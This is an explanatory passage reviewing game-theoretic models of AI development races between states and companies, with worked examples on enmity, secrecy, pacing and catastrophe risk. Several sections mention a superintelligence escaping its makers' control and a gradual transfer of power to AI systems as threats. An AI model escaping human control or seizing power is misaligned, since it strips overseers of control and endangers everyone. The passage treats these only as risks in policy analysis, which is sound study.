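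|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 12% |
| 5 | 62% | 31% |
| 10 | 73% | 42% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

The same rivals with the same enmity face no risk of disaster in the first row and an even chance of it in the last. When luck plays a large part, a state that cuts corners gains little for the danger it accepts. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that, unless risk is zero, it rises with decisiveness both when states know nothing about capabilities and when they know only their own. For public capabilities, they showed only that risk is higher at very high decisiveness than at very low. In their simulations of that case, risk rose steeply, then fell slightly once m passed 20.

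They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more confident of success. Spending rose until the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US GDP. The project went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered World War II, which could explain the haste without any change in decisiveness.

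### Why public knowledge can calm a race or inflame it

When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that one is far ahead. The one behind then has little to gain from recklessness, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they instead find that they are nearly level, a small cut in safety could determine who wins, so both cut safety deeply. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness.

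As luck matters more, a laggard is more likely to win, which is dangerous because laggards tend to be less careful. But cutting corners also improves a competitor's chances less, which encourages everyone to be safer. Rivals who know they are nearly level respond strongly to this second effect, because small cuts in safety made the most difference in their race. A weak state that cannot see its rival's position responds more slowly. As luck matters more, a race therefore becomes safer faster if the rivals can see each other's positions than if they cannot.

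In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and less dangerous when m is below 6. The difference can be tiny even with no limit on decisiveness, where the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49 percent under both conditions.

This overturns part of the earlier finding on information. States that do not know even their own capability are still at least as safe as states that know only their own. But the conclusion that bitter rivals should keep their capabilities secret from each other holds only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure how decisive a lead is, and suggest inferring competitors' beliefs about this from how confidently those competitors predict progress.

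The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give offer only loose support for their model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a race with private capabilities, in which a state that thought itself weak took risks that credible disclosure might have prevented. They use the space race as their example of close rivals with public capabilities, because the United States revived a delayed satellite programme after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. In both cases American leaders thought they were behind and sped up, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. In addition, the main danger of the missile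 race was war, whereas the model is about accidents in development.

### Dividing an industry among more firms

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each extra team brings its own capability, so the field's total capability grows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds total resources fixed as the number of firms grows. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share the same resources, a larger fraction of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

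They also identify a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI and above which they race even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm in the second situation may as well take part and hope to win, because it would suffer the catastrophe even if it stayed out.

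An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent. Even a firm certain to win expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI. But a firm that stays out while others race expects −8. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it expects −6.8. Joining is therefore better unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points or more. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* could not produce this result, because some team always builds the AI and there is no payoff for leaving it unbuilt.

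Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer in markets with few firms, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on capability.

Other models qualify the effect of adding competitors. Gan found that extra companies make each one race harder, assuming that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If every company instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, each may devote a smaller share of its computing power to capability research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead firms to deploy too early but can also lead them to delay, since a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments.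 Models in which cutting safety always helps a firm win omit this reason to wait.

### What changes when the assumptions change

The assumption of a single winner matters because it supports high values of e. The research organisation RAND describes two opposing views of an early lead in AGI. One is that the lead tends to erode as rivals invest and imitate, and the other is that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that make the lead permanent. If the loser could still expect 60 percent of what the winner gets, e would be 0.4. In the no-information case with µ = 1, the risk with five teams would then be 50 percent, compared with 80 percent when the loser gets nothing.

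Both models also start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues then let overall safety depend partly on the loser, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests, and found that the race became riskier. With no information, e = 1, µ = 1 and unlimited decisiveness, their formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster when only the winner's safety counts and 75 percent when both states' safety counts equally. Each state gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own care in the second case, which is the hazard externality again. A model that counts only the winner's safety can therefore exaggerate the contest motive while understating the total danger.

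In the basic model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. There is certainly some trade-off in practice, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. But the size of the trade-off is not fixed. If a unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, equilibrium safety with no information would double. At e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to zero with two teams and from 80 to 60 percent with five.

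Some safety work may not slow capability research at all. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from serving customers to safety research, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the baseline scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. A company that relies on sales to pay for its chips might still eventually fall behind.

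Institutions can also change companies' incentives to invest in safety. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) attributes this mainly to regulation, liability and market forces, which make companies pay for their own failures. Liability could do the same for ordinary AI accidents, but it would do little to deter companies from risking a disaster that would leave no courts to enforce it.

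Each competitor in the 2013 model decides only once, so none can reward a rival's restraint or respond to a rival's haste. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Racing to Ruin* that monitoring and coordination over time therefore cannot arise in that model. In their own model, two firms keep developing the technology until they choose to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, competition pushes the technology no further than a definite limit. If each learns of the other's stop only after a delay, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Secrecy that protects rivals in a single decision could therefore harm them in a continuing race. According to Gan's account of related work, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in such a race.

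In the basic model, a disaster is also equally bad for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ on this. They suggest that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with war, where democracies take more care to limit casualties. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy cutting corners. A rival that minds disasters less can thus raise the danger even if neither side's enmity changes.

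Finally, both models exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Leaders can accept great danger at lower levels of enmity. If the alternative were a rival's safe victory, a team would accept any risk of disaster up to e to make sure of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A team would accept a 10 percent risk if its e were only slightly above 0.1.

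The no-information calculation still works when e is above 1. For two teams with an e of 2 and a µ of 1, it gives a 75 percent chance of disaster. Once e exceeds n/(n − 1), greater safety for all lowers every team's expected payoff, so the teams would reject even a perfectly enforced safety agreement. This threshold is 2 for two teams, which corresponds to a relative-gains weight of 1. It falls to 1.25 for five teams because each team expects to lose more often. A team that knows it is behind has a lower threshold. Complete safety on all sides would guarantee the leader's victory, so the team behind gains nothing from the agreement at e = 1 and is worse off with it at any higher value.

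## Models of states racing over time

Waiting can make a technology safer, because its developers have longer to learn how it fails, but a rival may deploy its own version in the meantime. Models with a single decision leave this tension out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose in every period whether to deploy or wait. The paper mainly covers AI that states use to gain power over one another, such as autonomous weapons, cyberweapons and systems that analyse intelligence.

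### A race in which states can wait

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful AI it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has no weaker version, so it can only wait or deploy its most powerful one. If the race has not ended, each state then has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

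Each deployment either wins the race, causes a disaster or fails harmlessly. When both states deploy, the more powerful version takes effect first. If the versions are equally powerful, chance decides which takes effect first. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk of disaster.

| Outcome | Payoff to a state |
|---|---|
| It wins | 0 |
| Its rival wins | −e |
| Either state causes a disaster | −1 |

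These are the payoffs of *Racing to the Precipice* with 1 subtracted from each, so enmity (e) means the same as before. The model can have several equilibria. Stafford and colleagues report the safest, so their results describe the best case for each race.

Suppose that both states are at level 2. If both wait until one reaches level 3, each has an even chance of winning and expects −e/2. Now suppose that the weaker version ends the race, by victory or disaster, with probability h, and causes a disaster with probability d. A state that deploys it avoids an expected loss of e/2 whenever the race ends, which is worth he/2, but accepts an expected loss of d. Both therefore wait as long as

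e × h ≤ 2d

If the weaker version ends the race 12.5 percent of the time and causes a disaster 1 percent of the time, states with an enmity of up to 0.16 wait for the safe technology. States with higher enmity deploy early, although both would do better if both waited. Stafford and colleagues found that higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster. The effects of the other factors they varied depend on the circumstances.

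### When a laggard gambles

To match the power of the leader's weaker version, a laggard must deploy its best technology, which it understands poorly. The table applies the model to a case where any full deployment has an 11 percent chance of disaster and the weaker version has a 1 percent chance. Level 1 technology ends the race 12.5 percent of the time, and the best level 2 technology ends it 25 percent of the time. Research is slow, with a 1 percent chance of progress per period.

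| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster with one state at level 2 and one at level 1 | Chance of disaster with both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.17 | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.95 | 45% | 7.5% |

At an enmity of 0.17, both states wait while one is ahead but deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. At 0.5, the leader already deploys the weaker version while the laggard waits, and the laggard's catching up changes almost nothing.

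In this example the laggard starts to gamble once enmity passes about 0.9. At 0.95 it deploys its best technology at once, even though a disaster is about seven times as likely as a victory, because it expects to lose if it waits and minds losing almost as much as a disaster. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at a 1 percent risk, and the total danger would fall from 45 to 7.5 percent.

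A race becomes dangerous when one state is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win without doing so. The leader may then take more risk as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Hatred of the leader is not enough to create this danger. A laggard whose technology has almost no chance of working gives up however much it dreads losing, and the race is then often at its safest. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants showed a similar tendency to cut corners when they were behind.

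The pattern also appears in versions of the model where a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or where even level 3 technology carries some danger. With three states, a race with one clear leader is safest when enmity is fairly low or the laggards' level of technology is low, while a three-way tie is safest when both are high.

A third country might conclude that it should help the laggard catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues advise caution, because reducing enmity may work better and does not require anyone to judge how capable the laggard is. If the third country misjudges that capability even slightly, its intervention could turn a harmless laggard into a reckless one. They assume that knowledge grows at a fixed rate however hard a state tries, so the model covers haste in deployment but not in research.

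### How making technology safer can add danger

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation, and Stafford and colleagues found that it can occur in a technology race. In their example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, with an enmity of 0.3. They vary the chance that full deployment causes a disaster and hold the risk from the weaker version at 5 percent.

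When the risk from full deployment is below about 17 percent, both states deploy fully at once. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard finds full deployment too dangerous and waits. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. The last column of the table below follows from the model's equations.

| Chance of disaster from one full deployment | What the states do | Total chance of disaster |
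|---|---|---|
| 6% | Both deploy fully at once | 6% |
| 16% | Both deploy fully at once | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; both deploy fully if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 25% | Both wait; both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |

Safety research that cut the risk of full deployment from 25 to 16 percent would therefore quadruple the total danger. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the race more dangerous than before. The leader waits at 25 percent because it no longer has to fear that a laggard would deploy recklessly after catching up.

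At an enmity of 0.6, the total danger peaks at a higher level, and full deployment must be riskier before the states hold back. Bitter rivals are therefore more likely to be deploying their most powerful technology already, in which case safety research only makes it less dangerous. Among milder rivals, the same research may tempt states to deploy when they would otherwise have waited. Stafford and colleagues mention autonomous weapons, which major powers had not fielded without human supervision because they feared mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to use.

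Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety technique until it makes a large difference, even though sharing it can look like the easiest form of cooperation because neither rival has to slow down. The alternative they suggest is to work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer. The jumps in the table are sharp partly because the model has only three levels of knowledge, and nobody has measured where the corresponding thresholds lie for AI.

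### Why a shared catastrophe may fail to deter

A state in this model holds back if full deployment is dangerous enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in a race for AGI.

Two rivals compete to deploy AGI, which is worth V to the leader and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

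leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it does not affect which is higher. Leading is better than following whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. But the leader expects to gain only if πV exceeds I plus its own expected loss from the catastrophe. Tan calls the range of prizes between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because rational rivals deploy there even though each expects to lose by doing so.

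Suppose that AGI is safe with probability 0.8, the prize is 50, deployment costs the leader 10, and each side loses 500 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is 40 − 100 − 10 = −70 and the follower's is −100, so each side would rather lead. If the loss from a catastrophe doubles, the payoffs fall to −170 and −200, and leading is still better by 30. But the suicide region, the range of prizes for which each side would rather lead even though the leader expects a loss, grows from 12.5–137.5 to 12.5–262.5.

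Tan argues that nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, holding back doesn't protect a country from a rival's mistake. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

Fear of the catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the advantage of leading in the example rises from 30 to 80. It rises to 130 if the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000. The developers most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to deploy first, if they think their own AGI is more likely to be safe than a rival's.

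Tan's result depends on comparing deployment with a future in which the rival deploys instead. If neither deploys, each gets 0, which is much better than −70. A state in the example should therefore wait if it thinks its rival is more than 30 percent likely to wait too, assuming it could otherwise be sure of deploying first. When the catastrophe costs 1,000, this threshold falls to 15 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore favours restraint by reducing the trust required, except when a state is certain its rival will deploy. Tan treats acceleration by the rival as the default once a race is under way, so the model describes a race in which states no longer hope for mutual restraint.

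The model also has only two players, who suffer the same loss in a catastrophe and learn about safety at the same speed. Tan expects the result to hold with more players, because the shared loss would still cancel between any two of them, but leaves the formal analysis of larger races and unequal losses to later work.

### RAND's models of the United States and China

How bad the risk looks before a race begins is central to Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay c, the expected cost of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone is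 then worthwhile when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.3. Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace raises a country's expected prize by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 1.2, but if c is higher, each country prefers to stay at the baseline as long as the other does. Suppose each country would lose 60 in a catastrophe. The threshold is then an extra 2 percentage points of risk, so a government that put the added risk at 1 point would race, while one that put it at 3 would be willing to hold back.

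Mutual acceleration remains stable at any value of c, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whether or not it accelerates too. Above the dividing line, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 1.2/c chance that its rival will also hold back. This threshold is 50 percent when c is 2.4 and 10 percent when c is 12.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, with some return from ordinary AI in the meantime. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when developing AI at the baseline pace brings high returns. A country that accelerates then has more to lose if its rival responds by accelerating permanently. As AGI comes to seem imminent, the threat of a later response deters less.

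*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), published by RAND in June 2026, presents a gloomier model. Its two players are the United States and China, and economic growth is highest when they cooperate. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging the other whether or not the other cooperates, so a game played once ends in mutual sabotage.

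Root then adds "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might produce, as well as repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Repeating a prisoner's dilemma usually weakens the incentive to compete, unless one side can eliminate the other. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes existential risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. The two countries might then support limits on proliferation.

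### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that counted all the risks of racing would not want to race, even if it cared only about itself. They start from the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing and revise its payoffs in three steps. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | A state races alone | A state holds back alone | Both race |
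|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Besides loss of control, they list misuse of an obedient AGI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Solving the technical problem of making AI follow its developers' intentions would remove only one of these dangers. Racing also shortens the time for safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

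The table shows that these dangers alone do not change the decision. In the second row, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third row, a state whose rival holds back does equally well by racing or holding back. Only the last step produces a stag hunt, so the argument depends heavily on how much a lone racer could gain and how much cooperation could offer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would let a state dominate its rivals. A state with slightly better AI than its rival may need a much larger lead before it can overpower that rival. Meanwhile the rival can steal the leading system, learn from its outputs or attack the data centres that run it.

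In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt, that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage. They also grant that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate the race, also make it extremely dangerous for the state that is winning.

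The first obstacle is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before its completion if superintelligence could disable the rival's arsenal. A rival that did not understand the stakes might not attack, but then there would be no race. The leader could try to work in secret, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety. If the rival can steal the technology, the leader loses its lead, but preventing the theft makes an attack more likely.

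A state that avoids war must still control the AI it builds. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if it escaped their control. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with anything slower, and that such speed leaves little time to develop methods of control. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which concerns deterrence by sabotage, treats an American superintelligence that escapes control as no better for China than American dominance.

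Even if the winner fully controlled its AI system, winning might defeat the purpose of the race. The few people who commanded the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, which would make a coup much easier. A democracy that raced to protect itself from an authoritarian rival could therefore win and then fall to a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the competition is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and mutual racing 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0, a state should hold back once it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do so. That threshold is 33 percent in the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table.

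In Perry World House's collection of commissioned papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could increase strategic stability, contrary to the view that racing is destabilising.

### How much depends on a government's estimates

The best reply to the case against racing comes from Katzke and Futerman's own example. Suppose that the United States could build superintelligence now and believes it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. By these estimates, building superintelligence halves the risk of the worst outcome, so a government that wants above all to survive builds it, despite believing that this carries a 10 percent risk of human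 extinction.

Fairly small changes in these numbers would change the decision. The government would hold back if it put the chance of losing control at 25 percent, or if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 percent. Lower enmity could also lead it to hold back. If China's system would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and its success were only 0.4 times as bad as a loss of control, the expected loss from holding back would be 9.2 percent of the worst outcome, just less than the 10 percent from building.

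Katzke and Futerman conclude that neither state would want to build superintelligence if it were sure the other would not. This follows in the example because the only benefit of winning is protection from the rival. A government that also expected great wealth, medical advances or lasting dominance might build the system even without a rival. The example also leaves out the risks of war and domestic tyranny, which are reasons not to build it.

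Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating the 20 percent chance of a Chinese project as fixed. They argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, while racing can convince the rival that it has no choice but to race too. If holding back would lower that chance to below 10 percent, the United States in the example should hold back.

These arguments mostly assume that the two governments see the same dangers. Abraham and colleagues assume this and acknowledge that real governments may draw different conclusions from the same information. In their game, if Washington put the added danger above the dividing line and Beijing put it below, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did, and Washington's best response would be to accelerate too. One government's fear of catastrophe would then not be enough for cooperation, even if its estimate were correct.

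## Models of competing AI companies

Companies in the same country face a simpler version of the problem governments face. They sell to the same customers, operate under the same laws and would lose their businesses in the same disaster. Economists have recently studied when such companies would slow down voluntarily, and have tried to distinguish each company's desire to beat its rivals from the risk it imposes on others.

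### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a speed of 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The danger depends only on that firm's capability, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

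Each firm's profit at a given moment is

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Any concern over relative position comes from β.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is a constant λ anywhere above it. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, while the hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. If both pace, moving at speed g along the threshold, their profits grow more slowly but face no hazard. With a discount rate of d, the two paths are worth these multiples of current profit:

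both race: 1 / (d − (α − β) + λ)

both pace: 1 / (d − g(α − β))

Joint pacing is worth more than racing when λ, the hazard rate from racing, exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that racing brings. If g is 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.05. If these are annual rates, both firms would prefer joint pacing once the hazard from racing exceeded 5 percent a year.

### When pacing can last

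The two firms will not always keep to a path they both prefer. Fudenberg and Koh work out which strategies are stable and find two cutoffs. Where the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, they use the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
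| Between the cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the same as the point where joint pacing becomes the better path, because each firm can see at once if the other speeds up and do the same. Neither can build a lead, so a firm that abandons pacing only gets joint racing.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice of a leader whose rival always races. If this leader stays on the threshold for a while, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. It prefers to keep racing as long as λ is below (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether it stays or races, so β does not affect the choice.

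A higher β therefore lowers the first cutoff and does not change the second. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the first cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Firms that hurt each other more gain less from racing together, because each one's progress cancels more of the other's. This differs from the one-decision races, where concern about a rival's success always made restraint harder. The effect is unambiguous only when the hazard is constant above the threshold. If the hazard keeps rising, a higher β also makes firms give less weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. Racing then remains stable over a wider range of hazards, and a higher β can either help or hinder pacing.

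Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Even above the upper cutoff, if two firms are tied and one is certain to race, the other gains nothing by slowing down, because the racing firm would develop dangerous frontier AI on its own. Racing is unstable above that cutoff only because a firm that found itself in the lead would slow down.

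Firms may also start pacing too late. When both are already above the threshold, they have to pause and bear the hazard until safety catches up. With the example's discount rate of 0.2 and hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched firms will wait up to about 2.3 years. If safety research needs longer than that, they prefer to race forever.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs when the hazard is constant. At a g of 0.8 they fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms that pace can then advance almost as fast as firms that race. Stafford and colleagues found that better safety techniques could tempt states to deploy early, but they considered techniques that make a given system less dangerous. In this model, safety progress raises the level of capability that is free of danger, so firms give up less by pacing.

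Cooperation that benefits the firms can still be unsafe for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard lies between the cutoffs and profits grow fast enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns racing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each waits during the other's turn because its own comes next. The firms in the model consider only their own lost profits from a disaster, so they may accept more danger than the public would.

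### Hidden capabilities and the value of a secret lead

A company's best model is often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, a capability is hidden from rivals and produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly starts racing can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead because the rival can't outpace it. In the example, a lag of one year gives a lead of 0.5, which raises the firm's profits about 10 percent above what it would earn in a level race.

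If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last at any lag. Between the two cutoffs, there is a longest lag at which pacing can last, assuming that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff.

To add concern over rank to Fudenberg and Koh's model, we can have each firm subtract r times its rival's profit from its own. This makes no difference at any r below 1 if there is no lag, because neither firm can get ahead, but it makes a large difference if there is one. The table gives the lag, in years, beyond which pacing fails in the example, with a discount rate of 0.2.

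| Hazard | r = 0 | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.14 | 13.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.16 | No limit | 8.4 | 3.0 |

In this model, a wish to stay ahead therefore defeats pacing only if a company can act on it in secret. When the hazard is just above the lower cutoff and r is 1/2, about ten weeks of secrecy is enough.

The commercial harm from a rival's progress, β, has a less consistent effect on the tolerable lag. A higher β makes a secret lead more profitable but also makes the race that follows more damaging. At r = 0 and a hazard of 0.10, raising β from 0.15 to 0.25 lengthens the tolerable lag from 3.0 to 4.5 years. At a hazard of 0.14, the same change shortens it from 13.9 to 12.2 years.

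Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. But disclosure alone would not end a race already under way. In the version of the model with a lag, racing by both firms is stable however short the lag, because a firm gains nothing by slowing while its rival races.

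### Trust when stopping is final

Faster detection can also do harm for a time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

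At moderate trust, each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Somewhat faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting, and can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. Very fast detection restores that equilibrium, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to respond promptly. A partial improvement in monitoring might therefore make voluntary restraint less likely. This problem arises because stopping is irreversible in this model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can resume development at any time, faster detection never makes pacing harder.

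The same model indicates how much danger competition for customers can add. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their capabilities, they stop after running a 22 percent chance of disaster. If a firm that is one unit ahead takes 73 percent of the market, the chance is between 44 and 78 percent, depending on the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh plot the equilibrium at the top of that range. Competition for market share alone can therefore more than triple the danger in the model, although the exact percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example.

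### Separating the contest from the hazard externality

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies this kind of reasoning to three companies. The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share constant throughout the period. It uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

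Safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later system less dangerous. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. When development is slower, developers know more about safety by the time each new capability arrives, but people are also exposed to already dangerous systems for more months. Gan combines the two effects in the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. A company slows down until the value of a month no longer outweighs its own reasons for hurrying.

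Those reasons depend on who makes the decision:

- Under a common rule, which sets one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff, the only cost of delay is that profits come later. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, one more month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points.
- A company that chooses alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so the reduction has to be three times as large, or 0.75 points.
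- If arriving early also helps a company win a commercial prize, the contest motive adds another 7.5 points. The total is about 8.3, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

The contest part is κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and the sensitivity κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Gan sets π at one half, and κ is 0.075 a month. With three companies, the contest part is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

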